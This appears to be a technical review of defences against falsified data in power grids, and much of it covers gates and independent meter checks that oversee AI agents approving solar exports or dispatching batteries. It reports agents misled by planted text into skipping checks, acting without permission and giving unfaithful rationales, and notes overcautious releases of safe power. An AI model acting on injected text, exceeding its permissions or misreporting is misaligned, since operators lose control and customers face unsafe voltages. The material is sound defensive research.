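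The early versions changed lines at random. Lakshminarayana and Yau (2018), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids*, pointed out that random changes cannot guarantee detection and gave formal criteria for choosing effective ones. Detection improves as the new grid differs more from the old, but larger changes cost more because utilities normally set their lines to keep generation cheap. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, small changes alone caught only 2% to 9% of attacks designed to evade both the residual tests and a neural network. Changes large enough to catch over 99% raised the cost of generation on a 14-bus network by 1.6%.

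Xiao and Weng have since found cheaper changes by training a diffusion model, the kind of AI best known for generating images, to propose which lines to adjust and by how much. On a simulated 118-bus network with adjustable devices on about a fifth of its lines, the residual tests caught 98.5% of attacks based on the old grid when the model chose the changes, at an average extra cost of $1,700 an hour. With an older optimization method, they caught 95.7% for $5,300 an hour. On a 300-bus network, they caught 97.3% for $5,400 with the diffusion model and 94.1% for $18,600 with the older method.

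Even $1,700 an hour comes to about $15 million over a year of continuous use. The tests also had a 5% false-alarm rate, or about 14 false alarms a day if the estimator ran every five minutes. About 6% of the proposed settings had no workable power flow, so an operator would have to screen the settings before using them.

The forger can also learn the new settings. Two papers, one by Chen and colleagues and one by Xiao and Weng, cite earlier analysis suggesting that changing the settings every hour or every few hours may be enough to prevent this. When Xiao and Weng let a simulated attacker collect measurements over time, detection fell under every version of the defence. It fell fastest with the older method, which tends to choose similar settings when demand is similar. Choosing at random among five good proposals kept detection higher because the attacker's data came from a wider mix of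 settings.

Researchers have begun to test moving-target defence beyond pure simulation. *ROAM* (2026) presents a version controlled by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Its developers ran it on a hardware-in-the-loop testbed, which connected real equipment to a simulated grid with 118 buses and 19 phasor units. Each reshuffle took less than 18 milliseconds on average, and the blind window during reshuffling averaged 2.6% of the decision cycle. These results are good evidence that the controls are fast enough, but they do not show how the changes would affect the lines and customers of a working grid.

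### Watermarking the control signals

Watermarking adds a small secret signal to a command, such as a generator's output setting, without changing the grid's lines. The equipment responds slightly to the signal, so untampered measurements contain a trace of it. According to *An Online Detection Framework for Cyber Attacks on Automatic Generation Control* (2017), everyone may know the signal's statistical properties, but only the generating unit that adds the signal may know its actual values.

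Xie (2023), in *Secure Monitoring and Control of Solar Power Distribution System Through Dynamic Watermarking*, gives a simple example with one measured quantity x:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b [u(t) + e(t)] + w(t+1).

Here u is the ordinary command, e is the secret signal, w is random disturbance, and a and b are known constants. The detector receives a reported measurement z, which should equal x, and runs two tests on it:

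1. The average of [z(t+1) − a z(t) − b u(t) − b e(t)]² should equal the variance of w.
2. The average of [z(t+1) − a z(t) − b u(t)]² should equal the variance of w plus b² times the variance of e.

Suppose b is 1, the variance of w is 4 and the variance of e is 1. Genuine measurements then average 4 on the first test and 5 on the second. If someone replaces them with a recording of yesterday's measurements, the first test averages 6, because it subtracts today's secret signal, which the recording doesn't contain, and leaves in yesterday's.

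*Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) proves that a dishonest sensor can pass both tests forever only if the average power of its distortion is zero. The proof covers an infinitely long run, but a real detector has to decide after a limited time, so it needs a tolerance and can miss a small or brief distortion.

A watermark also protects only measurements that respond to the command carrying it, so it suits a control loop better than the thousands of readings behind a state estimate. One such loop is automatic generation control, which adjusts generators to keep the grid's frequency steady. In Power Magazine's *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems*, P. R. Kumar of Texas A&M University describes a four-area simulation of this loop. An attack began at minute 10, and the watermark detector raised the alarm at minute 11, while an operator would normally have noticed at minute 18.

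Watermarking has the strongest record on real power equipment, although the equipment is small. Xie argues that simulation cannot settle whether watermarking works, because the tiny watermark signal has to survive real electrical noise, which nobody can model exactly. Xie's team therefore tested it in a laboratory on two connected inverters, the devices that convert a solar panel's direct current to alternating current. When they attacked the first inverter, its test variance roughly doubled, from 298 to 619, while the second inverter's stayed at 259. An attack on the second raised its variance from 259 to 708 and left the first unchanged. The tests therefore detected each attack and identified the inverter under attack.

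*Cyber-Secure and Safe Operation of Solar Photovoltaic Power Distribution Systems* reports further tests on a grid-connected 3-kilowatt inverter and on a hardware-in-the-loop system. In 2023, Xie listed as future work a demonstration at a utility's Indiana solar farm, which has two 2-megawatt fields.

### Comparing readings with forecasts and past behaviour

A forged state may obey the network equations and still be unusual for the grid. Operators can look for such states without new hardware by comparing each estimate with the grid's recent behaviour. If customers at a bus have drawn about 20 MW all afternoon and their estimated demand suddenly jumps to 60 MW, an operator has reason to look closer.

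Morgenstern and Routtenberg compared each set of readings with the previous one. Demand normally changes slightly at most buses, whereas they assumed that a forger would falsify readings at only a few. Their method looks for a change concentrated at a few buses, so it can identify those buses and estimate the grid's state without the false data. On a simulated 30-bus network, it outperformed earlier methods. It needs an initial set of readings known to be sound, and it assumes that generator meters are too well secured to falsify.

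The comparison depends on the quality of its baseline. Drayer and Routtenberg warn that comparing consecutive readings works poorly against gradual changes. Using a forecast avoids that weakness, but Morgenstern and Routtenberg note that a reliable one is not always available and can take considerable resources to produce. Real events can also cause false alarms, since a factory starting up could look like a sudden change at one bus.

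More recent work assumes less about the attacker. Das and colleagues designed a detector that compares each new measurement with a weighted average of the ones just before it. It needs an upper limit on the size of the random disturbances, but not their exact distribution or a model of the attack. In simulations, it performed about as well as an optimal version of CUSUM, a standard test that adds up small deviations until they become significant. The team tested it on general control systems, so its performance on a power grid is still unknown.

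### Learned detectors

A learned detector is a program trained on examples of normal and falsified data. In their 2020 survey, Sayghe and colleagues found that such detectors outperformed the residual tests. They also found that support vector machines, which look for the widest gap between two classes of data, were the most accurate of the common supervised methods. But most of the experiments were simulations, and most of the training attacks were random, unlike those a careful forger would choose. Real examples of attacks are scarce, which makes it hard to train a detector on anything more realistic.

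Graph-based detectors also use information about how the grid is connected. Drayer and Routtenberg built an early one without machine learning. Voltages normally vary smoothly between neighbouring buses, and falsified data tends to make the variation rougher. Their method filters out the smooth variation and raises an alarm if too much remains. It caught a wide range of attacks that the residual tests missed, though only on a simulated 14-bus network.

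*Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) adds constraints from the loops in a grid. The differences in angle around any closed loop must sum to zero. In the three-bus triangle, the angle falls by 5 degrees from bus 1 to bus 2 and by 3 from bus 2 to bus 3, then rises by 8 from bus 3 back to bus 1. On simulated networks of 14 to 118 buses, detectors with such constraints separated normal from falsified data better than detectors that learned from data alone. The tested attacks came from a model that had also learned the grid from data. The constraints should help less against a forger who knows the grid exactly and can produce readings that satisfy them.

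*Attention-Enhanced Graph Filtering for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026) addresses the harder case of forgeries that satisfy the full AC equations, and aims to both detect and locate the falsified data.

An attacker may also study the detector. Chen and colleagues tested four ways of hardening a neural-network detector that is then left unchanged. The hardened detectors correctly classified 90% to 99% of ordinary data and simpler attacks, but on all three test grids they caught no attacks by an attacker who kept probing the current version. Two defences that vary the detector caught 72% to 92% of such attacks.

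Chen and colleagues therefore combined a changing detector with a changing grid. They trained a pool of ten neural networks that vote on each set of readings, and replaced the pool whenever the line settings changed. They also trained some of the networks on evasive attacks, which takes longer. The results for the 14-bus network were as follows.

| Defence | Evasive attacks caught | Extra generation cost | Training time |
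|---|---|---|---|
| Pool of ten networks, six trained on evasive attacks | 94.2% | none | 64 minutes |
| Large line changes with residual tests | over 99% | 1.6% | none |
| Medium line changes with a pool of ten | over 99% | 0.96% | 18 minutes |
| Small line changes with a pool of ten, one trained on evasive attacks | over 99% | 0.1% | 26 minutes |

The last combination costs a sixteenth as much in generation as large line changes alone. The operator can train the next pool before the lines change, so the 26 minutes need not leave a gap in protection. These rates apply to an attacker who knows the old line settings and the old detector but has not yet learned the new ones. They also come from simulated grids where every measurement was available, but real grids have gaps in their metering. Chen and colleagues leave to future work any tests on large real grids, which have communication delays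 and stray readings.

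## Checking an AI agent's solar export decisions with independent meters

Protecting the state estimate of a whole grid takes many secure meters or costly changes to the lines. An operator approving a single action needs fewer safeguards, because the action will change only a few voltages or flows enough to matter. Xia tested whether a few independent meters could make such approvals safe when an AI agent decides how much solar power a local network should accept.

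### The export decision

When a solar unit sends power into a distribution feeder, the local network between a substation and its customers, the voltage near the unit rises. The US standard that Xia uses allows 0.95 to 1.05 per unit (multiples of the nominal voltage), or 114 to 126 volts on a 120-volt supply. At midday, when panels produce a lot and customers use little, exports can push the voltage over the upper limit, so network operators cap them.

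A fixed export cap wastes solar power whenever the network could have taken more. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Export limit guidance note* (2024) describes a newer arrangement, flexible export limits, in which the operator signals customers' inverters to raise or lower their exports as conditions change. Powercor, an Australian network company, planned to offer these limits from 1 July 2026 to customers who could otherwise export nothing (*Flexible exports is coming*, 2026). In its trial, customers exported freely more than 90% of the time.

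Setting flexible export limits requires knowing how much power the network can take at a given place and time. The Australian Energy Regulator warns that operators who assess this poorly may set limits too low. They could also set them too high, which is the danger in Xia's study.

In each of Xia's cases, two to five solar units in one area are running at no more than a fifth of their available power, and the operator receives a request to let them export more. The request is safe if every voltage on the feeder would stay within the standard's limits after the increase. Approving an unsafe request exposes customers to excessive voltage, while refusing a safe one wastes solar power.

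### Trying the action on a digital twin

The usual safeguard is a gate built on a digital twin, a computer model of a plant or network that predicts what an action would do. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, built one for agents that operate transmission equipment. The agent has no direct access to the controls. It can only submit a command in a fixed format, such as opening a line, changing a generator's output or cutting off part of the load at a bus. The gate handles each command as follows:

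1. It checks that the command has the right format and names real equipment.
2. It applies the command to the twin and computes the resulting flows with the DC approximation.
3. It releases the command only if the network stays in one piece and the line flows, generator outputs and load cuts stay within their limits.
4. Otherwise it does nothing and sends a human operator a list of the limits that the command would break.

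The gate checks a proposed action regardless of the agent's reasons for it. If an instruction hidden in a maintenance document led an agent to propose opening a heavily loaded line, a filter that searches text for suspicious phrases might miss the instruction, but the twin would still show the resulting overload.

Rafy tested the TwinGridShield gate on a simulated 14-bus network, with a random program standing in for a manipulated agent. In 500 trials, the program proposed 421 unsafe actions. A check of the command format let all 421 through and a text filter let through 210, but TwinGridShield let through none. It also blocked no safe actions and took less than a millisecond per decision.

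The zero result shows only that the software follows its own rule, because Rafy used the same network model to run the gate and to decide which actions counted as unsafe. In a separate experiment, the gate received wrong information. When the true load at each bus differed from the gate's figure by up to 20%, the gate approved 5.63% of unsafe actions. When the lines could safely carry 20% less than the records said, it approved 30.09%, and even a 5% overstatement led it to approve 10.24%. Overstated ratings do more harm because they all make the grid look safer, while errors in the loads partly cancel.

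Rafy also lists what the gate does not account for, including AC voltages, out-of-date records of the network's layout, and actions that are safe individually but harmful in sequence. Without AC voltages, the gate could not check a solar export request.

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a different kind of gate, which controls the agent's conduct in a model of the Greek transmission network. The agent may use only approved tools, may take only a limited number of steps, and needs an operator's permission for any action with side effects. The software inserts every number in the results directly from the solver or database, so the agent cannot invent one. These rules held in all 1,416 test runs with four language models. Without the gate, one of the same models acted without permission in all 45 runs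 that required it.

That gate flags measurements that are missing or wildly implausible. A false but plausible reading would reach the operator with the correct unit and time attached. Mylonas and colleagues note in a footnote that their software always gives the same output for the same input, but that this does not make the input certain.

### Why the agent and the gate err together

A twin can predict the effect of an action correctly and still give the wrong answer if it starts from the wrong voltages. Xia calls the result a shared-evidence failure. The gate approves an unsafe action because it relies on the same corrupted evidence as the agent, so its approval adds no assurance.

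To see when this can happen, an operator needs to know which instruments, channels and records each piece of evidence depends on. In Xia's feeder, the state estimate uses a few sensors at the substation, voltage regulators and automated switches, along with telemetry from the solar units and load forecasts that are typically off by 30%. It also relies on records of how the utility has wired and configured the feeder. An ordinary twin gate uses the same inputs, so its evidence would not be independent even if its software were written separately from the agent's.

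The solar telemetry is the most exposed input because it often travels through the cloud services of equipment makers or of aggregators, which are companies that manage many small units together. Forescout (2025) found 46 vulnerabilities in the products of three leading inverter makers. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* describes an attack in December 2025 that cut communications between at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and their network operators. The attack did not falsify any readings that the operators relied on.

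Residual tests offer little protection here because the solar readings have high leverage. In Xia's simulated attacks, the falsified data typically raised the chi-square statistic by 0.9, but triggering the alarm would have taken a rise of about 30.

### Re-checking the claim at the meter

Xia's remedy adds evidence from smart meters, which measure the voltage where customers and solar units connect to the feeder. The study assumes that their readings reach the utility through a separate channel that the attacker does not control. After the ordinary twin gate has approved a request, the independent check takes these steps:

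1. The twin calculates how much the release would raise the voltage at each metered point. It starts from the export caps that the operator has set and does not use the output that the solar units report.
2. The gate picks the four points with the largest predicted rise and reads the smart meters there.
3. At each point, it adds the predicted rise to the meter's reading and compares the sum with the limit.
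4. If all four sums pass, it releases a quarter or half of the requested power as a trial and reads the meters again.
5. If the voltages have changed as predicted, it approves the rest. If any check fails, it rejects the request and tells a human operator which one.

The comparison in step 3 is

y + Δv ≤ 1.05 + τ,

where y is the meter reading, Δv is the predicted rise and τ is a tolerance, which Xia set to zero in the main tests. Voltage is not a conserved quantity, but the predicted rise comes from the network equations, which require the current entering and leaving each bus to balance.

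Suppose false telemetry makes the estimator put the voltage at one customer's connection at 1.038 per unit, while the smart meter there reads 1.043. The twin predicts a rise of 0.010. The ordinary gate adds this rise to the estimate, gets 1.048 and approves the request. The independent check adds it to the meter reading and rejects the request because the result, 1.053, is over the limit.

Xia recommends using the meter to re-check the claim that the action is safe, rather than to test the estimate. A more familiar test would raise an alarm if the meter and the estimate disagreed, but here they differ by only 0.005, about one and a half times the simulated smart meter's standard error of about 0.003. That gap is too small to be suspicious, yet it decides whether the voltage will exceed the limit.

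The re-check is only as accurate as the meter and the prediction. If the meter reads 0.003 too low, the voltage could reach 1.053 and still pass. The twin's error was typically 0.0008 in the simulation. But if the predicted voltage rise is right, false solar telemetry cannot increase the possible overshoot at a metered point.

Ranking the meters by predicted voltage rise is safer than ranking them by expected voltage. The predicted rise depends mainly on the action and the network records. Expected voltage depends on the twin's estimate, so false telemetry could make the most endangered point look safe and drop it from the list. When Xia ranked the meters by expected voltage, the share of unsafe requests approved under attack rose from 3.2% to 15%.

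### The trial step

Adding the predicted rise to a sound reading does not help if the prediction is wrong, so the trial step tests the prediction on the real network.

Suppose the meter reads 1.036 and the twin again predicts a rise of 0.010. The sum is 1.046, so the request passes the first comparison and the gate releases half the power. This should raise the voltage by 0.005, but the meter shows a rise of 0.011, so the twin has badly underestimated the effect. The voltage is now 1.047, still within the limit, but releasing the other half would take it to about 1.058.

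The trial can detect fairly small errors in the prediction because the same meter takes both readings. If the meter always reads slightly high or low, that error cancels when one reading is subtracted from the other. This leaves random scatter of about 0.001 in each reading.

The trial has to be small enough to be safe even if the model is wrong. The gate tries half the requested export if, after allowing for meter error, the voltage would stay below the limit even with a rise 50% larger than predicted. Otherwise it tries a quarter. The smaller trial is safer but produces a smaller change, which is harder to distinguish from noise.

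Like watermarking, the trial deliberately disturbs the system and checks the response, but it tests the twin's model instead of the measurements.

### Results with falsified solar telemetry

Xia ran the tests on a standard simulated feeder with 123 buses and added 26 solar systems with a combined capacity of 8.13 megawatts. One simulation stood in for the real feeder, and a hidden evaluator judged every action by its effect on that simulation. The operator had a separate model built from records, which could be wrong.

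All 1,654 requests would have brought the highest voltage close to the safety limit. The unsafe ones would have raised it to between 1.0505 and 1.065 per unit, and the safe ones to between 1.04 and 1.0495. With accurate data, the ordinary twin gate with bad-data detection approved only 3% of unsafe requests and rejected only 3% of safe ones.

Xia then simulated an attacker who controlled all the solar telemetry and knew the operator's model, but could not alter the smart meters or the utility's sensors. The second column below shows results under that attack, and the third shows how often each gate rejected safe requests when nothing was wrong.

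| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Twin with bad-data detection | 95% | 3% |
| Same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Solar units re-read and compared with the estimate | 94% | 3% |
| Solar units re-read and added to the predicted rise | 82% | 18% |
| Smart meters compared with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
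| Smart meters added to the predicted rise | 3.2% | 21% |
| Same, followed by the trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

Safety margins are a poor substitute for better evidence. A 1% margin blocked every safe request in the set but still let through more than a fifth of the unsafe ones, because the attacker knew the margin and could account for it. Reading the solar units again barely helped, because the attacker supplied the same false values.

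The trial step added almost nothing here, as Xia had predicted. False telemetry corrupts the starting voltage but barely affects the twin's prediction of the change, so the response in the trial matches the prediction. The trial step approved 94% of unsafe requests when used without the first comparison.

The 3.1% figure comes from 147 unsafe requests and has a 95% confidence interval of 1.3% to 7.3%. The full check approved none of the requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%. Xia also tried attacks adapted to each gate, and these attacks got 20% of unsafe requests past an amended version of the independent check.

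The test set exaggerates the problem of false rejections, which affected 22% of safe requests. The comparison with the smart meters rejected 56% of the safe requests that would have ended within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those that would have ended between 0.75% and 1% below it. A utility whose requests mostly leave more room would see few false rejections. It could also skip the check when the twin predicts a comfortable margin, but an attacker might then try to make an unsafe request appear to have one.

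Adding meters reduces unsafe approvals but increases false rejections. With one meter, the full check approved 19% of unsafe requests under attack, and with sixteen it approved 0.2%. False rejections rose from 11% to 37%, because each extra meter is another chance for a slightly high reading to cross the limit. Xia suggests using more meters with a small positive tolerance. More accurate meters reduce both kinds of error. Without the trial step, cutting the meters' constant error from 0.5% to 0.1% reduced unsafe approvals from 4.0% to 1.4% and false rejections from 36% to 9%.

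### Why not put the readings into the estimator?

A grid engineer might object that the estimator is already designed to combine readings from different sources. The utility could add the four smart-meter readings to its data and combine them with the other readings using weighted least squares.

Xia tested this with the same readings. For a fair comparison, Xia adjusted both methods to reject 10% of safe requests on half of the cases, then compared them on the other half. The estimator with the extra readings approved 32% of unsafe requests under attack, while the direct comparison with the limit approved 8%. The 8% is higher than the 3.2% in the table because rejecting fewer safe requests required a looser tolerance. On the second half of the cases, both methods rejected 15% to 18% of safe requests, so a utility could not rely on settings from one set of cases to give the same rejection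 rate on another.

The estimator did worse because it treats the smart meter readings as just a few more measurements to fit alongside the solar readings, which have about the same stated accuracy and more influence on the fit. In a typical case, the four new readings removed only 16% of the error that the attack had introduced at the metered points. The direct comparison does not use the solar telemetry to determine the starting voltage.

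Giving the solar telemetry much less weight largely solved the problem. The estimator then approved 10.4% of unsafe requests and the direct comparison approved 8.4%, a difference that chance could explain. But the utility would have to decide in advance which channel to distrust, choose the weight and recalibrate its bad-data tests.

The estimator was better in some other cases. When the attacker controlled only the telemetry of the units making the request, the version with reduced weights approved about 8 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than the direct comparison. The estimator still had plenty of sound solar data that it could use to correct the false readings, while the direct comparison uses only four meters.

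### Wrong phase records

The independent check is weaker when the network records are wrong. A feeder carries power on three conductors, called phases, each with its own voltage. Large solar units connect to all three phases, but many smaller units connect to only one. If the records put a single-phase unit on the wrong phase, the twin predicts most of the voltage rise on that wrong phase.

Smart meters only partly solve this problem. Their readings are independent of the solar telemetry, but the utility uses the same records to work out which phase each meter is on. If those records are wrong, an accurate reading may be compared with the wrong prediction.

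When the records listed the requesting unit on the wrong phase, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests. Comparing smart meter readings with the limit reduced this to 28%, the trial step alone reduced it to 21%, and both together reduced it to 12%. The trial step was therefore the more effective part against this error, although it was nearly useless against false telemetry. The full check also rejected 30% of safe requests in these cases, though an operator would want to know about a faulty model even when the request was harmless.

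Many of the remaining misses came from trials that were too small. In most of them, a chosen meter would have shown a clearly larger voltage rise than predicted if all the power had been released. But the gate had usually released only a quarter of it, so the discrepancy was typically just 1.9 times the measurement noise. In 27% of the misses, none of the four meters was at a point that went over the voltage limit. A second reading or a larger trial would catch more errors, but a larger trial could itself push the voltage too high.

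Phase errors are common enough for this weakness to matter. Blakely, Reno and Feng, in *Spectral Clustering for Customer Phase Identification Using AMI Voltage Timeseries*, studied 15 months of smart-meter data from three feeders in the northeastern United States, each with about 1,000 customers. Voltages on the same phase tend to rise and fall together, so an algorithm can group customers by comparing their voltage histories. On the first feeder, where the utility had already put extra work into correcting its model, the algorithm disagreed with the utility's phase label for about 9% of customers. On each of the other two, it disagreed for about 18%.

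Blakely and colleagues had no complete set of verified labels, but they checked the results against the transformers that customers shared and, where the wires were visible, against Google Street View. A utility could use the same method to correct its records before relying on a gate. The method would complement the trial step because it uses months of readings instead of two readings.

Xia also tested other mistakes in the records. The last column gives results for the full check, including the trial step.

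| Error in the records | Unsafe requests approved by the ordinary gate | Unsafe requests approved by the full check |
|---|---|---|
| Solar unit on the wrong phase | 42% | 12% |
| Branch line with 60% more impedance than recorded | 24% | 10% |
| Voltage regulator recorded one step too low | 14% | 1% |
| Solar unit's automatic voltage control off but recorded as on | 12% | 3% |

When the records listed the wrong position for a switch, bad-data detection blocked every request, safe or unsafe, so nobody could have exported more until the utility fixed the records.

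### Would an agent check without a gate?

The gate results apply to any source of requests, whether a language model, a conventional program or a person. In further trials, Xia had three of Anthropic's Claude models make the decisions: Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. The 1,500 episodes covered 150 simulated cases. In each episode, the agent could run the estimator, get predictions from the twin, read up to 12 smart meters and make one trial step. It could then approve the request in full or in part, reject it or refer it to a human. The tools labelled the source of each piece of data.

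The agents did better than Xia expected. Since they saw the same estimate and used the same twin as the ordinary gate, Xia had expected them to make the same mistakes. With no gate and no instructions to check, Haiku read smart meters in 89% of episodes, Opus in 97% and Sonnet in all of them. When the agents saw readings above the estimate near the solar units, they reduced the release, rejected it or referred it to a human. None of the 174 unsafe requests with falsified telemetry ended in a violation, whereas a simple script that trusted the estimate would have caused one every time.

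The agents were also more cautious than necessary. When the data was sound and the request was safe, they released only 68% to 76% of the requested power, while the trusting script, with the independent gate checking its decisions, released 96%. Relying on the agents' own caution would therefore waste more solar power than pairing a simple program with a good gate.

Wrong phase records caused four violations for Haiku, one for Sonnet and none for Opus, out of 23 unsafe requests each. With the checking procedure in the prompt, the counts were one, four and two, but these differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. A script that followed the written procedure exactly caused six violations. Rules short enough to write in a prompt are cruder than the gate's statistical tests, so an agent can follow them exactly and still approve an unsafe request.

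Two of the three models approved a few unsafe requests because text in the data discouraged checking. The independent gate would have blocked all of these requests. Across all the decisions the agents made without a gate or a written procedure, enforcing the gate would have prevented seven of eight violations, caused no new ones, and reduced the safe power released by at most 4 percentage points.

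The agents' own trial steps also carried some risk. Of the 1,027 episodes that included a trial step, 7 had one that pushed the voltage over the limit, though by no more than 0.07%. The gate's half-size trial would have kept the voltage within the limit for every decision the agents made. This is one reason to let the gate choose the trial size and the meters to read.

### Voluntary and compulsory checking

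In a separate study, Haiku and Sonnet had the independent check as a tool. In the voluntary version, the agent could choose whether to call the tool, and the simulated grid carried out whatever the agent decided. In the compulsory version, the grid accepted an approval only if the check had passed the exact export caps being approved. Each model ran 298 episodes of each version, on the same cases and with the same meter readings.

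When the check was optional, Haiku used it in 93% of episodes and Sonnet in all of them. Making it compulsory raised Haiku's use to nearly 100% but did not reduce violations. Out of 164 unsafe requests, Haiku had 10 violations when the check was optional and 12 when it was compulsory, and Sonnet had 11 and 14. Chance could explain both increases. Nearly all the violations came from approvals that the check had passed, mostly with wrong phase records. For these two models, improving the check would have helped more than requiring its use.

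A script that never called the checking tool caused 72 violations when checking was voluntary and none when it was compulsory, because the grid then rejected all its approvals and released no extra solar power. Compulsory checking therefore protects against an agent that skips the check because of a software update, misleading text or a different model. With compulsory checking, the share of safe power released was 5 percentage points lower for Haiku and 2 points lower for Sonnet, but these differences could be due to chance.

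These trials cover one family of models and tools that Xia designed. The labels on the data may have encouraged the agents to compare sources, and agents with less informative tools might check less often. With about 50 cases per condition, the trials could also miss rare failures.

### From one simulated feeder to a working network

All the results come from a single simulated feeder, and every request near the limit arose in the section served by one voltage regulator. The simulation consists of separate snapshots, so it does not show what happens when clouds pass or customers switch equipment on during a check. It also assumes that meter errors are normally distributed and that readings arrive without delay. Xia proposes tests on larger feeders, over time and with real inverters.

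Slow meter readings may limit where utilities can use the method. The calculation takes a fraction of a millisecond, but requesting a reading from a smart meter takes minutes, and the trial step needs a second round of readings. The method is fast enough for an occasional decision to release more solar power, but may be too slow for export limits that closely follow the network's condition.

The check does help utilities that need to explain their decisions. Wilden reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and set maintenance priorities, but that outputs they cannot audit hold back wider use. To audit an approval under Xia's method, an engineer can repeat the additions by hand using four meter readings, four predicted rises and the limit. Checking the predicted rises takes more work, because they depend on the twin and its records.

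A utility would also have to verify that its smart meters are independent of its solar telemetry, which the simulation assumes. If the same cloud service or login gives access to both, one intrusion could falsify both sets of readings, and the smart meters would offer little more protection than reading the compromised solar units a second time.

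## Checking the messages AI agents send each other on a power network

In Xia's tests, the agents received false telemetry and independent meters exposed it. An agent can also receive true measurements and report something false, and the next agent in a chain may act on that report.

Software for grid operators is moving towards teams of agents. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* presents AI agents for control rooms, where operators now need different tools and programming skills for each kind of simulation. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) tests software that checks agents' messages against physics before the grid carries out an action. The paper calls a confident output that contradicts physics a "cyber-physical hallucination".

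### A chain of three agents

The main tests used a simulated rural feeder with 97 buses at 20 kilovolts. Its 96 loads peak at 10.6 megawatts (MW), but its wind farms and other adjustable renewable generators have a capacity of 45.7 MW. Without control, at least one bus would be outside the permitted voltage range (0.95 to 1.05 per unit) 31% of the time. To prevent this, the operator can charge batteries that hold 27.5 megawatt-hours (MWh) or curtail the generators (reduce their output).

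Three agents run every 15 minutes:

1. A forecaster predicts the load and renewable output at each bus.
2. A state estimator uses the forecast and the measurements to estimate the voltage at each bus.
3. A dispatcher decides how much to charge or discharge the batteries, and how much generation to curtail, in each of six zones.

The dispatcher is a very small language model, with 830,000 parameters, trained to imitate an optimizer that is given the true state of the feeder. It reports its settings and a short rationale that includes the total curtailment.

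An error early in the chain can spread. If the forecaster predicts too little wind, the estimator may underestimate the voltages and the dispatcher may then curtail too little, even if both handle their inputs correctly.

The measurements in these tests contained only ordinary meter error, and the false information entered through the messages. Bahi and Masrur define eight types of error, including:

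- a unit or scale slip, such as reporting 400 kilowatts as 4 MW;
- a stale replay, in which an agent sends an old message as if it were current;
- a drift, in which the reported figures move gradually away from the truth;
- an unfaithful rationale, such as stating a total curtailment of 3 MW when the settings add up to 2 MW.

A dispatcher's message also counts as false if it is in the wrong format, or if its action would exceed the equipment's limits or push a voltage out of range. A reported load or voltage counts as false only if it is wrong by more than a set tolerance.

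### Testing claims with residuals

GridAnchor treats each number in a message as a claim and calculates residuals, which measure how far the claim is from what the measurements, the other claims and a simplified grid model imply. Some residuals compare a claim directly with a meter reading. If the estimator reports 1.032 per unit at a bus where the meter reads 1.041, the residual is −0.009, more than four times the meter's typical error of 0.2%. Only 16 buses have voltage meters. At the others, the software can compare the claimed voltage with the value the grid model gives for the claimed loads and generation.

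Another residual comes from the power balance of the whole feeder:

power from the substation = loads + losses + battery charging − generation.

Suppose the forecaster claims 6 MW of load and 9 MW of generation, the batteries are idle and the losses are 0.1 MW. The feeder should then send 2.9 MW out through the substation. If the substation meter shows only 1.9 MW, the claims are off by 1 MW in total, although the balance alone does not show which one is wrong.

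For the dispatcher, the software compares the stated effect of an action with the computed effect. It can add up the curtailment in the six zones and compare the sum with the stated total. It can also predict the voltages that the action would produce:

new voltages = current voltages + S × (change in power at each bus),

where S is a table showing how much each bus's voltage rises for each extra megawatt at every other bus and at the bus itself. A further residual compares each claim with its value in the previous step, after any corrections.

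A neural network uses the residuals to score each claim, with higher scores for claims more likely to be false. Bahi and Masrur trained it on simulated days into which they had inserted errors. In one run, removing the residuals and leaving only the raw claims and measurements reduced the overall detection score from 0.875 to 0.773 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### From scores to alarms

The network's scores are not probabilities, so a score of 0.8 has no fixed false-alarm rate. GridAnchor therefore compares each new score with the scores of sound claims from 39 calibration days, using a method called conformal prediction. It calculates

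p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration scores).

If 9 out of 999 sound claims scored at least as high as the new one, p is 10/1000, or 1%. Raising an alarm whenever p is 5% or less should flag about 5% of sound claims, as long as the calibration days resemble the day of the test. Unlike the chi-square test used in state estimation, this method doesn't require the errors to follow bell curves. On steps without inserted errors, it flagged 5.07% of sound claims against a target of 5%, while a chi-square threshold set for the same rate flagged 0.9%.

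The software compares each claim only with others of its kind, such as voltages with voltages. When it pooled all six kinds in one run, the false-alarm rate ranged from 0.6% for one kind to 26% for another.

Each step contains up to about 300 claims, so a 5% false-alarm rate for each could produce about 15 false alarms every 15 minutes. To avoid this, GridAnchor uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sets a stricter threshold when it tests many claims together. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest i for which

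i-th smallest p-value ≤ q × i / (number of claims).

The software then flags the i claims with the smallest p-values. With 300 claims and q set to 0.1, as in the tests, the first three thresholds are 0.00033, 0.00067 and 0.001. If the three smallest p-values are 0.0002, 0.0005 and 0.004, and no larger p-value meets its threshold, the software flags two claims.

The procedure is meant to keep sound claims to at most 10% of those flagged, on average over all steps. They made up 18%, and 47% on steps with an inserted error. The proof behind the procedure assumes that claims are independent, but claims about one feeder are physically linked. One false claim can therefore make sound ones look suspicious, just as one faulty meter can give its neighbours large residuals in state estimation. The false-alarm rate for sound claims rose from about 5% to 17% when the same step contained a false claim.

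When GridAnchor flagged anything, an average of 85% of the claims it flagged were actually correct. This average includes steps with no inserted error, about a tenth of which had false flags. An operator should therefore treat a flag as a reason to re-check the whole message, since the flagged number may well be correct.

### Repairing a flagged action

After an alarm, the software works down the chain:

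1. It replaces any flagged forecast values with the last values that passed the check.
2. It runs the estimator again on the corrected forecast and checks the new voltages. If any are still flagged, it replaces them with its own estimates.
3. If the dispatcher's inputs have changed, it asks the dispatcher for a new action and checks that too.
4. If the dispatcher's message is still flagged, it changes the action as little as possible to keep the predicted voltages within limits.

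The last step solves an optimization problem:

minimize the weighted squared change to the proposed action,

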